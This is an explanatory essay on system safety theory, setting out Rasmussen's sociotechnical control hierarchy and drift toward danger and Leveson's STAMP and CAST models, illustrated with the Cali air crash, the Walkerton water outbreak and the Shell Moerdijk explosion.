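# From systems theory to safety engineering: Rasmussen's sociotechnical hierarchy and Leveson's STAMP

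## Why safety is treated as a property of the whole system

System safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent complex technology from causing deaths, property destruction or other serious losses. It began in the 1950s among American aerospace engineers working on military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes her work as an extension of theirs in *Safety III* (2020). She and the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed much of the field's current theory. Rasmussen argued in 1997 that controlling hazards involves everyone from legislators to machine operators. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, explains accidents as failures of that control. Both researchers start from the idea that safety is a property of the whole system rather than any single part.

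A small accident in England illustrates the idea. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, reported it in October 1981 in the newsletter *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. At another company's plant, a computer controlled a batch reactor, a vessel that makes one load of product at a time. The computer set the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat of the reaction. Its programmers had been instructed that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

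In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson describes this as an accident in which every part, including the software, worked as specified, but the parts together produced a hazard. She calls this kind of accident a system accident, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In Kletz's account, however, the oil level was normal and the signal was false, and by the time the operators had established this, the reactor was already too hot. Something in the oil sensing had therefore gone wrong, and a better sensor would have prevented the release that day. But the same accident could have happened without a component failure, as Leveson argues, because a true signal at the same moment would have frozen the same valves.

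The company had carried out a hazard study, but Kletz found that the study team had treated the computer as a "black box" whose workings they did not need to understand. He classed this as a fault of analysis, separate from faults in hardware or software. He recommended asking exactly what the computer would do, and what would follow, for every possible deviation in flow, temperature, pressure, power or signal.

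### Accidents as chains of events

Most accident analysis uses an event-chain model, which describes an accident as a sequence of failures and errors, each leading to the next. A fault tree works backward from the loss to its causes, joining them with "and" gates where all of them must occur and "or" gates where one is enough. An event tree works forward from a first event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

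Leveson grants that these models work well for physical failures in fairly simple systems. Her example is a pressurised tank that corrodes, weakens and bursts. Engineers can coat the metal against moisture, make the wall thicker, fit a diaphragm that relieves the pressure, or put up mesh screens to catch fragments. Each measure breaks the chain at a different link. The trees also let engineers calculate probabilities. If each of two relief valves fails to open once in a hundred demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in ten thousand demands.

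That arithmetic does not help with a part that does what its designers specified. For example, a box marked "software fails" would not explain what happened at the English reactor. Backup parts can also introduce new interactions. Leveson reports that in flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

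Leveson has a more basic objection to event chains. Every event has earlier events and conditions behind it, so investigators who trace a chain backward never reach a natural beginning. They stop for practical reasons, several of which Leveson (2011) sets out in *Engineering a Safer World*. They may reach a familiar kind of event, or the first one that somebody could have done something about. They may also run out of information, or arrive at an explanation that the organisation finds politically acceptable. Following Rasmussen, Leveson adds that the search often ends at an operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person. Whatever event the search stops at is then called the root cause.

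The history of the DC-10 airliner shows how blaming an operator can leave a hazard in place. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging control cables. The pilot managed to land. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and made only a change to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the same sequence brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered modifications that removed the hazard only after this second accident.

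### One typed letter at Cali

People who agree on the events of an accident can still disagree about what connects them. Leveson's example is American Airlines Flight 965, which was approaching Cali, Colombia, about two hours late on the evening of 20 December 1995. The sequence below follows the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*. The air traffic controller offered a straight-in landing from the north, which required a fast descent into a valley between mountain ridges, and the crew accepted it to save time. Their new route led to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked "R" on the paper chart. One of the pilots typed R into the flight management system (FMS), the computer that holds navigation data and can steer the aircraft through the autopilot. The screen listed twelve beacons in order of distance, but Rozo was not among them because the database would produce it only under its full name. The first beacon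 on the list was Romeo, near Bogotá, some 150 nautical miles away. A pilot selected it, and the aircraft turned left toward the mountains, still descending. The crew apparently did not notice for about a minute. They then began to turn back, but the ground-proximity alarm sounded only 13 seconds before impact. Four of the 163 people on board survived.

Leveson takes two undisputed events, the pilot's request for the Rozo approach and the typing of R, and finds seven explanations that could link them:

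- In the rush to descend, the pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the waypoint without the normal verification from the other pilot.
- The chart and the database used different identifiers for Rozo.
- The FMS gave no feedback that the first beacon listed was not the closest one with that identifier.
- American Airlines had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers or trained them adequately in the logic of the FMS.
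- Jeppesen-Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the database, had not told airlines how the two differed.
- No single worldwide standard governed the suppliers of such databases.

Each explanation accounts for the typed letter and suggests a different remedy. People's answers depended on the purpose of their inquiry. The Colombian investigators attributed the crash to the crew and listed the mismatched names and the logic of the FMS display as contributing factors, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*. A US jury had to divide responsibility for some $300 million in payments to victims and families. It assigned 75 per cent to American, 17 per cent to Jeppesen and 8 per cent to Honeywell, the maker of the computer, CBS News reported in *Jury*.

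In its *Cali Accident Report*, Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, discusses nearly everything on Leveson's list and urges the FAA to make electronic displays match the charts. Its investigators thus considered the wider system even with event-chain thinking. The problem is more that findings ranked below a "cause" may not lead to required fixes. Leveson cites an Airbus whose flight-control computers had played a part in earlier incidents but had not been labelled a cause. The fix was therefore recommended rather than mandatory, China Airlines postponed it, and 264 people died at Nagoya in 1994.

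The Colombian report also contains good evidence against remedies aimed only at pilots. American Airlines had already taught well over 95 per cent of its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew kept trying to program the flight management system while flying toward a mountain. The Cali crew had probably attended that training. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about relying on automation is not enough.

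After Cali, however, regulators required airliners to carry equipment that compares their position with a terrain database and warns crews much earlier. This remedy did not depend on agreement about which explanation was right, and the FAA credits it with a significant fall in such crashes worldwide. The equipment acts as a barrier just before the last event in the chain, and event-chain reasoning is well suited to finding such barriers.

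### What systems theory adds

Leveson's alternative rests on systems theory from the mid-twentieth century. Scientists usually study a complicated thing by taking it apart and examining the pieces. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson explains that this method assumes the pieces operate independently, they behave the same alone as they do in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and the rules for putting them back together are simple.

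Gerald Weinberg, in *An Introduction to General Systems Thinking* (1975), distinguished three kinds of system by how well analysis and statistics work on them. Structural mechanics deals with organised simplicity, where engineers can examine the interactions in pairs. A gas shows unorganised complexity. Nobody can follow every molecule, but there are so many, moving so randomly, that averages describe them well. Living things, societies and much modern engineering show organised complexity. They are too complex for complete analysis and too structured for averages to be reliable. Leveson thinks this description fits software particularly well.

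Systems theory developed in the 1930s and 1940s to deal with organised complexity. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied it to control and communications engineering. Ludwig von Bertalanffy worked out similar ideas in biology and proposed combining them into one general theory. Leveson takes from Bertalanffy the distinction between closed systems, which settle into equilibrium, and open systems, which exchange things with their surroundings and can be thrown out of balance. A chemical plant is open in this sense, so something has to keep correcting it.

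Leveson takes two pairs of ideas from the British systems theorist Peter Checkland: emergence and hierarchy, and communication and control. A hierarchy is a series of levels of organisation, each more complex than the one below. An upper level controls a lower one by imposing constraints on what it may do, and it needs feedback, which is information from the lower level about whether the constraints hold. For the English reactor, one such constraint would be that catalyst must not go in without enough cooling water. This constraint concerns the relation between two valves, so neither valve can satisfy or break it alone.

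W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, supplied the conditions for control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, needs a goal, a means of action, a model of what it controls, and a way to observe it. A household thermostat has all four:

- Its goal is a set temperature, say 20 °C. Without one, no reading would count as too cold.
- Its means of action is a switch that turns the boiler on and off. If the switch jams, the right decision changes nothing.
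- Its model is the designer's assumption that a running boiler warms the room. Connected to an air conditioner, the same thermostat would chill a cold room further.
- Its observation comes from a thermometer. Above a hot radiator, the thermometer will give an accurate reading of the wrong air, and the room will stay cold although every part works.

Leveson notes that delays in sensors, in actuators and in the process itself also limit how well any controller can correct a disturbance. For example, a radiator stays warm after the boiler stops, so the room gets warmer than intended. The reactor's operators ran into this limit when they lost control of the heat while still checking the oil.

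Ashby's conditions also draw attention to the air traffic controller's limited information, which the search for a cause at Cali passed over. He could issue clearances, but the airspace had no radar, so he knew only what the crew told him. Two of the captain's position reports did not fit the times at which he made them. The controller lacked the training and the fluency in English to probe further, and in his experience crews arriving from the north knew about the mountains. Aeronautica Civil found that he had followed the rules and had neither caused nor contributed to the accident. That seems a fair judgement of the man, but an analyst who thinks in terms of control would also ask why the person directing traffic among mountains had no independent way to observe it.

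### Safety and reliability

If safety depends on such relations, it cannot be the same thing as reliability. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. They can establish a valve's reliability on a test bench, but Leveson argues that they cannot determine whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. Similarly, she notes that a gun may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but is no longer safe when fired in a crowded shopping mall, even though it is just as reliable.

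Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so may do more damage. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The reactor and the gun are good evidence that it is not sufficient. She argues that it is not necessary largely by pointing to fail-safe designs, in which a broken part leaves the system in a harmless state. That part need not be reliable, but the design still depends on something else to bring about the harmless state. She also concedes that the contrast between reliability and safety is a little too neat, since heat or magnetic interference can affect a component's reliability too.

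### What "emergent" means

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, and in her 2004 article she uses "emergent" and "irreducible" interchangeably. In a strict philosophical sense, nobody could deduce an irreducible property even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. In a weaker sense, an emergent property comes from the way the parts interact, and no part has it alone. Her example, taken from Checkland, fits the weaker sense. The shape of an apple means nothing in a description of a single cell, yet she accepts that the cells can eventually explain it.

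The philosopher Daniel Little (2016) noticed the discrepancy in *Accident analysis and systems thinking*. Leveson asks what generates the levels of a system and how emergent properties relate to constraints on the components, and answering these questions requires explaining the system in terms of its components. Little therefore places her close to the social theorist Dave Elder-Vass, for whom emergent properties depend on the composition and interactions of the parts.

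His reading is persuasive, and engineers need it, because if safety were irreducible in the strict sense, no study of a design could reveal a hazard in advance. In the weaker sense, the objection to part-by-part analysis is a practical one, because somebody has to examine the interactions, and a large system may have more of them than anyone can follow. Leveson thinks software has made this worse by removing the physical limits that once kept designs simple. The interactions in the English reactor were few enough to follow. People who knew the program, the valves and the chemistry could have predicted the release by asking what would happen if the controls froze just after the catalyst went in.

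## Rasmussen's model: levels of control and the drift toward danger

The interactions that affect safety involve people's decisions as well as valves and software. At the English plant, somebody chose the instruction that the programmers followed, and a study team chose not to look inside the computer. Over several decades, Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory traced such decisions through higher levels of organizations and society. They began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study operators, the people who planned the operators' work, managers, and finally the laws that influence managers. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) combined these in one model, in which every level of society helps to control a hazardous physical process.

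### Six levels of control

Rasmussen's model is a hierarchy with the work, including the hazardous process, at the bottom. Each of the five levels above it exerts control over the level below and receives information from below.

| Level | What it passes down | What comes up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses and public opinion |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
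| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |

People at each level interpret what they receive and add details that only they know. Legislators weigh safety against employment and the trade balance. Regulators, unions and industry associations turn the resulting laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and each company has to fit those rules to its own equipment. *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, uses the term "vertical integration" for a system in which decisions at the top affect practice at the bottom and information from the bottom reaches the people making them. Without vertical integration, the system can lose control of its hazard.

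Outside pressures act on different levels of the hierarchy. Politics and public awareness affect the top, markets and financial pressure affect companies, changes in skills and education affect the workforce, and new technology affects the work itself. The levels also respond at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management structures, and that law was slower still. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, and the equipment might have changed by then.

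US law therefore also has a "general duty" clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and lets them decide how. Rasmussen saw this as a form of feedback control, because the people who know the local conditions write the detailed rules. Critics worried that such laws were too loose to enforce, so agencies typically required companies to document their compliance. The approach depends heavily on the quality of the information passed up the hierarchy.

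### Why Rasmussen rejected one discipline per level

Lawyers and political scientists usually study the top levels, management researchers and psychologists the middle, and engineers the bottom. Those who study the upper levels tend to compare many organisations without looking closely at what those organisations do. Rasmussen thought this encouraged the idea that management is the same profession in a hospital, a factory or a bank. He recalled that after a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official warned that safety might decline because banks and investors were increasingly running ships.

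He also found that people adapt to improvements in ways that a study of one level alone does not predict. For example, some research on anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths suggested that road users changed their behaviour in ways that cancelled part of the benefit.

Rasmussen wanted "vertical" studies instead, which follow one type of hazard through every level. His map of the shipping industry illustrates what they can find. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition weakened the influence of insurers and national authorities. Shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and neither group kept legislators adequately informed. Shipyards relied on established practice even though the technology was changing quickly. A study of captains alone would have found only that the guidance they received was inadequate.

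### How work drifts

Rasmussen's second main idea, migration, starts from the freedom workers have in how they do any job. A procedure usually covers one task in isolation, while workers have several tasks under way at once. Rasmussen argues that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by following normal practice.

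He pictures the available ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one, the company fails economically. Beyond another, the workload becomes unacceptable. Beyond the last, people lose control of the process. Work then moves within the space as follows:

1. Local conditions vary, so people keep trying slightly different methods. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian movement, the random jostling of particles in a gas.
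2. Through this variation people discover which methods take less effort, and they move away from the workload boundary.
3. Managers reward methods that cost less, which moves work away from economic failure.
4. Both pressures push work toward the boundary of safe performance.
5. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only for as long as they continue.
6. If somebody crosses the safety boundary and cannot get back, an accident may follow.

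On this view, a normal variation in someone's behaviour can trigger an accident after the conditions for it have built up over years. Rasmussen adds that if a safety measure had prevented that trigger, another trigger would very likely have caused the accident later. This is plausible for measures aimed at a single trigger, but less so for the terrain warnings that regulators required after Cali, which work regardless of why the aircraft is on the wrong path.

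### Why layered defences decay unseen

Designers of hazardous systems usually provide several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing harm. Rasmussen noticed that the extra safeguards also hide the failure. A worker who skips a check saves time at once and sees no ill effect, because the other safeguards still hold. Each person's margin for error therefore depends on whether people in other departments have maintained their own safeguards, which that person usually cannot tell. Under constant pressure to cut costs, the safeguards are likely to deteriorate together.

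One of Rasmussen's main examples is the Zeebrugge disaster of March 1987, when the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized. He drew a tree of the decisions behind the accident. Some affected the ship's stability: a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Others affected how it docked and left port. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais and required a different docking procedure. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns then encouraged unsafe rules of thumb.

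In Rasmussen's account, each department was trying to keep its own costs down, and none could see the whole system. The tree is good evidence that many departments contributed, but weaker evidence of migration, because it does not record when each practice began or how far it had moved.

### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra margin of safety that designers added, as some drivers apparently did with anti-lock brakes. Adding margin could even do harm if the new design made loss of control more sudden. Campaigns for a better safety culture can maintain the margin, but only if they continue indefinitely. He thought it more promising to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to workers, and let workers learn to cope near them. Operating close to a known boundary could improve efficiency, and it may also be safer than demanding a large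 margin that erodes unpredictably.

To apply this to a particular hazard, an analyst first identifies everyone who helps to control it and then examines four things about each of them:

- **Objectives.** Do they know their production and safety targets in a form they can act on?
- **Information.** Can they observe the actual state of the system and compare it with those targets? Rasmussen writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".
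- **Competence.** Do they know the hazard and how it responds to their actions? This includes practical skill as well as formal knowledge.
- **Commitment.** Will they give safety enough priority and money, and does their daily work prompt them to think about it?

Objectives, information and competence roughly match Ashby's conditions for control. Commitment has no counterpart in a thermostat, but it matters for human controllers because they have budgets and careers to protect.

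### AcciMap

Rasmussen and his Swedish colleague Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap, a diagram to help analysts find these controllers. It places the contributors to an accident on six levels, which differ slightly from those of the ladder: national government, regulators and associations, local government, company planning, physical events and people's actions, and equipment and surroundings.

In Rasmussen's example, a truck spills oil into a drinking-water supply. The lower levels of the map show the truck travelling too fast in snow, going into a ditch beside a narrow road and rupturing its tank. The upper levels show the decisions that shaped these events. The map connects the road's condition to maintenance and public budgets, the driver's plans to transport schedules and company policy, and the tank to design regulations and the supplier's usual practice. Most of these are ordinary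 decisions rather than errors. The lower levels still form a chain of events, which Leveson's later model does not use.

Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMaps between 2000 and 2015, on subjects from rail crashes to public health. The maps contained between 7 and 71 causal factors, with an average of 38. Fifteen studies gave no details of how the analysts built the map. The reviewers cite research by Kate Branford, who found that AcciMap analyses did not always identify the causes of an accident correctly or lead to the best corrective action.

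Waterson and colleagues suggest that demands for reliability may be misplaced, because people use AcciMaps to explore an accident and explain it to others. This is a fair defence of the method as a teaching tool, but it is less convincing when an organisation plans to spend money on the recommendations, since another analyst might have made different ones. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues also questioned the method's capability in *Complexity theory in accident causation*, after applying it to 11 catastrophes.

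### The Walkerton test

In May 2000 bacteria from cattle manure entered the drinking water of Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill, as O’Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, recorded after leading the public inquiry. Vicente and Christoffersen (2006) used the inquiry's evidence to test Rasmussen's framework. The framework predicts that such an accident will have causes at every level, that pressures will have been at work for a long time, and that the people involved will have lacked feedback about the danger. They found close agreement. O’Connor's own findings show why:

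- **Government.** Provincial budget cuts ended government laboratory testing for municipalities in 1996. The province did not require the laboratories that took over to report bad results to health officials.
- **Regulator.** The environment ministry's inspectors failed to detect the utility's improper treatment and monitoring. The ministry also failed to ensure that a vulnerable well, Well 5, had continuous monitors.
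- **Management.** The utility's commissioners did not respond properly to a 1998 inspection report that raised significant concerns.
- **Staff.** For more than 20 years, employees skipped the chlorine measurement on most days and made up the entries.
- **Work.** After days of heavy rain, contamination entered Well 5, mainly or entirely from manure on a nearby farm. The farmer had followed proper practices.

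The missing feedback delayed the public warning. On 17 May a laboratory told the utility's general manager that samples contained *E. coli*. The health unit advised residents to boil their water on 21 May, but did not learn of the results until 23 May. O'Connor concluded that a reporting rule would have led to this advice by 19 May and prevented hundreds of illnesses. He also found that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak. This supports Rasmussen's remedy, since such monitors make a boundary visible.

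Walkerton is a fairly easy test of the framework, though. O'Connor's inquiry heard 114 witnesses, from residents to the provincial premier, and was always likely to find faults at several levels. Some of the evidence also fits the framework poorly. The false entries began long before the budget cuts and look more like a settled habit than a drift. The general manager hid the test results because he did not want health officials to know that he had run another well without chlorination. O'Connor estimated that honesty on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. A model of people doing normal work under pressure does not explain this concealment well.

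### Locating the boundary and measuring the drift

Rasmussen's remedy requires somebody to know where the boundary is. He thought that predictive risk analysis could locate it for well-structured systems with multiple technical defences, such as nuclear and chemical plants. He conceded that doing so for less structured work was "still a research issue". He placed ferry accidents in a middle category, where safety had improved mainly through the study of past accidents. Zeebrugge, one of his main illustrations of migration, is therefore outside the category in which he was most confident of finding the boundary.

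Migration is also much easier to see afterwards. Waterson and Jenkins point out in *Methodological considerations in using AcciMaps and the Risk Management Framework* that operators often find it difficult to detect. Analysts who start from accidents do not see the organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe, so they cannot tell how often pressure leads to disaster.

Even after an accident, the role of pressure can be hard to establish. Waterson and Jenkins examined infection outbreaks that killed an estimated 90 people at an English hospital trust between 2004 and 2006. They suspected that government targets had led managers to put bed occupancy ahead of infection control, but could not isolate the targets' effect. Rasmussen attributed several accidents, including Chernobyl, to pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment. Chernobyl was a Soviet state plant,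 so commercial competition can hardly have caused the pressure there.

Measurements taken before an accident would be better evidence. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, called for risk management based on observing the actual level of safety and comparing it with an explicit target. Progress toward this has been slow. *Data-driven risk assessment framework for railway operation accidents* (2026) uses AcciMap to extract risk factors from incident records and feeds them into a statistical model, which quantifies the contributors to accidents but does not track movement toward a boundary.

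Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, comes closer. When a request between two programs fails, the software can try again. Each retry may rescue a request but also adds work, so a change that helps locally can push the whole system toward overload. Krasnovsky calculates the remaining margin by subtracting the share of all attempts that are retries from a declared limit. In two test runs, the software made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, a share of 16.7 per cent against a limit of 50 per cent. The margin was the same in both, but the share had been falling in one run and rising toward the limit in the other. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20 per cent, the margin shrank although the software's behaviour had not changed. The method can therefore distinguish a system's drift toward its boundary from a change in the boundary itself.

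These tests used scripted faults and lasted about three minutes each. Krasnovsky chose the limits administratively and has not yet shown that crossing them leads to a service failure, or that the measured direction predicts where the system will go. The method also leaves out organisational pressures, which drive migration in Rasmussen's model.

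## STAMP and CAST: accidents explained as inadequate control

Rasmussen's model still treats the accident as a chain of events at its lowest levels. Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents in terms of control at every level, including the machinery. Leveson proposed in 2004 that accidents happen when a system's controls do not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or unsafe interactions between parts. Component failures still matter, but the analyst also has to ask why a part failed and why nothing else contained the effects.

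### Constraints, process models and levels

The basic concept in STAMP is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold for the system to avoid a hazard. Leveson turns the constraint on catalyst and cooling water at the English reactor into a specific requirement for its programmers that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. That order alone would not have been enough because the water was already flowing, but too slowly, so a safe rule would also have to specify how much water must flow.

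Physical parts can enforce constraints too. Designers of the space shuttle *Challenger* relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in the booster rocket. Software lacks many of the physical limits that constrain older machinery, so engineers have to identify the necessary constraints and build them in. Leveson calls this lack of limits the "curse of flexibility".

A controller enforces a constraint using a process model, which is its representation of the state and behaviour of what it controls. The model has to cover how the variables should relate to each other, their current values, and the ways the process can change. A pilot who supervises an autopilot also needs a model of the autopilot. Leveson thinks that accidents, particularly system accidents, most often result from a mismatch between a process model and reality. In one case, a computer's model still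 represented an aircraft as airborne after it had landed, so the computer overrode the pilots' attempts to brake. A process model may be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is missing, inaccurate or late.

The remaining part of STAMP is the hierarchy of control, which Leveson draws as two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. In her American version, both run from Congress through regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts to company management. The development side continues to project managers, designers and manufacturers, and the operating side to the people and computers that run the physical process. The two sides need to communicate, with manufacturers telling users what they assumed about operating conditions and users reporting how the equipment performs. For example, the designers of early pacemakers assumed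 that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later used pacemakers in children, so the designers had to revisit their safety analysis.

Rasmussen had treated design as an input to his model, so the development hierarchy is one of Leveson's main changes. Another is her focus on keeping the system out of a hazardous state, whereas Rasmussen and Svedung concentrated on what follows once the hazard is released. She kept his levels of society, his emphasis on feedback and his account of migration. Although she criticized event chains, STAMP includes them as a special case, and analysts who use it still list the events of an accident to find out what needs explaining.

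### Where control breaks down

Leveson's 2004 classification sorts control flaws by their place in the control loop:

- **The controller does not enforce the constraint.** It may follow an unsuitable procedure or have a wrong process model, or nobody may have identified the hazard. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4, but its engineers had not changed the navigation software to match. On the first flight this software sent an error message, the steering software treated the message as flight data and issued an unsafe command, and the rocket was lost.
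- **Several controllers coordinate badly.** Leveson counts this as another form of inadequate enforcement. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The officer responsible for tracking aircraft thought her area ended at the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area further north thought she was tracking aircraft there too.
- **The command does not take effect.** At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve did not respond to a command. The operators did not realise this, because their indicator showed the electrical signal to the valve rather than its position.
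- **Feedback is missing, wrong or late.** At Cali, the cockpit displays left out waypoints behind the aircraft. This made it harder for the crew to realise that they had already passed the one they were looking for.

These categories overlap. Three Mile Island involved both a stuck valve and misleading feedback, and missing feedback often causes a wrong process model. The overlap does little harm to an investigator who wants to find every contributor, but it makes it harder to count flaws across many accidents or to check whether two analysts have found the same ones.

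In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson also redefines risk in terms of how effectively controls enforce the constraints, instead of the probability and severity of failures. Engineers using STAMP therefore do not have to invent a probability for a software design error. However, the definition alone does not give them a number for comparing plants.

### CAST at Shell Moerdijk

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) turns STAMP into a procedure for investigating accidents. The analyst identifies the hazards and constraints, draws the control structure as it stood at the time, and lists the events. The analyst then starts with the physical equipment and works upward, asking what each controller was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, and why this seemed right at the time. Finally, the analyst examines factors that affect the whole structure, such as safety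 culture and gradual change.

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* applies the procedure to an explosion at a Dutch chemical plant on 3 June 2014, using the Dutch Safety Board's report. Shell's staff had replaced the catalyst in two connected reactors and were restarting them. They first had to soak the catalyst pellets in liquid ethylbenzene and warm the liquid. Too little of it reached some of the pellets in the second reactor. Ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst there, the heat could not escape, and the reaction ran out of control. The reactor exploded, scattering debris up to 800 metres away and injuring two workers.

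**Equipment.** When the liquid level rose in a vessel that separated liquid from gas, an automatic device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned waste gas. The device worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose from 7 bar to more than 90 bar in about two minutes, too fast for the relief devices. Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst. This is not quite certain, because a control computer reset after one high-level alarm that night but not after the next, so the outlet stayed shut. The Safety Board could not explain the difference, and Leveson recommends examining the software closely.

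**Operators.** The two people in charge knew the unit in normal production but had never restarted it after a catalyst change, which happened only every three or four years. The control system gave them little help because it was configured for normal production. Shell's design data specified heating at 30°C per hour, but the work instructions omitted this figure, and the staff agreed on 50°C per hour. Their screens showed the temperature but not how fast it was rising. They took the unstable pressure and repeated alarms for normal because earlier restarts had been similar. The alarms for high reactor temperature sounded only 23 seconds before the explosion.

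**Plant management.** Operators wrote the work instructions because they found the designers' manual too intricate to use. They based the 2014 version on the one from 2011, which came from 2007. During these revisions, staff had removed the required flow of nitrogen, which helped to spread the liquid over the pellets, from the instructions. This resembles Rasmussen's migration, although the motive was to keep the instructions short and focused rather than to save money. Nitrogen flowed at 240 kilograms per hour that night, against a design figure of 475. Restoring the old figure might not have been enough, since Shell later determined that the reactor needed about 1,700.

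**Engineering and the catalyst supplier.** In 1977 Shell tested ethylbenzene with the catalyst it then used and found no reaction. It later chose a different catalyst after tests that did not include ethylbenzene. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, which considerably increased the catalyst's content of hexavalent chromium compounds. The new safety information sheet reflected this change, but the manufacturer did not point it out, and Shell assumed in its 2014 risk screening that the catalyst had the same properties as before. *Boom what happened*, published by the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, reports a similar explanation from Shell's safety engineer, Marion den Hollander: the company had not tested the reaction because it considered ethylbenzene inert. Shell had also missed a warning in 2010, when a reactor of the same design in Nanhai, China, overheated by hundreds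 of degrees. The operators there suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak.

Dutch regulators checked that the company had the right procedures on paper and made spot checks of their use. Shell Moerdijk scored highly, and companies with good scores needed less supervision. In five years, the inspectors only once examined how the plant identified hazards. They rated it "moderate" and did not follow up. This feedback loop was badly designed, because a good impression reduced the inspections that might have corrected it.

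Leveson attributes every accident to the same root cause, a control structure that was not adequate to prevent it. This is true almost by definition, so the value of CAST depends on the details it brings out. In the Moerdijk case, many of those details were already in the Safety Board's report, which Leveson considers much better than most. She had to assume parts of Shell's control structure, and dozens of her questions remained unanswered, including why Shell left the restart to manual control. The analysis is therefore better evidence that CAST helps investigators ask good questions than that it finds causes other methods miss. Some of its recommendations, such as making safety management "more effective", are too general to act on.

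Investigators using CAST leave blame to the courts. In 2019 a Dutch court fined Shell €2.5 million for the Moerdijk explosion, ruling that the company had not taken enough measures to prevent such an accident, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

### Are some accidents inevitable?

Shell Moerdijk was a highly rated plant, and its engineers still overlooked the hazard for years. The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected such accidents. He developed what became known as normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise and criticise it. The theory concerns systems with two properties:

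- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling** means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others.

In a system with both properties, separate failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, a term that Leveson later extended to cases without any failure. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable, or "normal", and that extra safety devices could make them more likely by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

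Dulac and colleagues find his argument about redundancy compelling, but object that he considers no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, simplify the system or loosen the coupling between its parts. For instance, plugs that fit only the right sockets prevent wiring errors. Engineers also do not have to predict every accident. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

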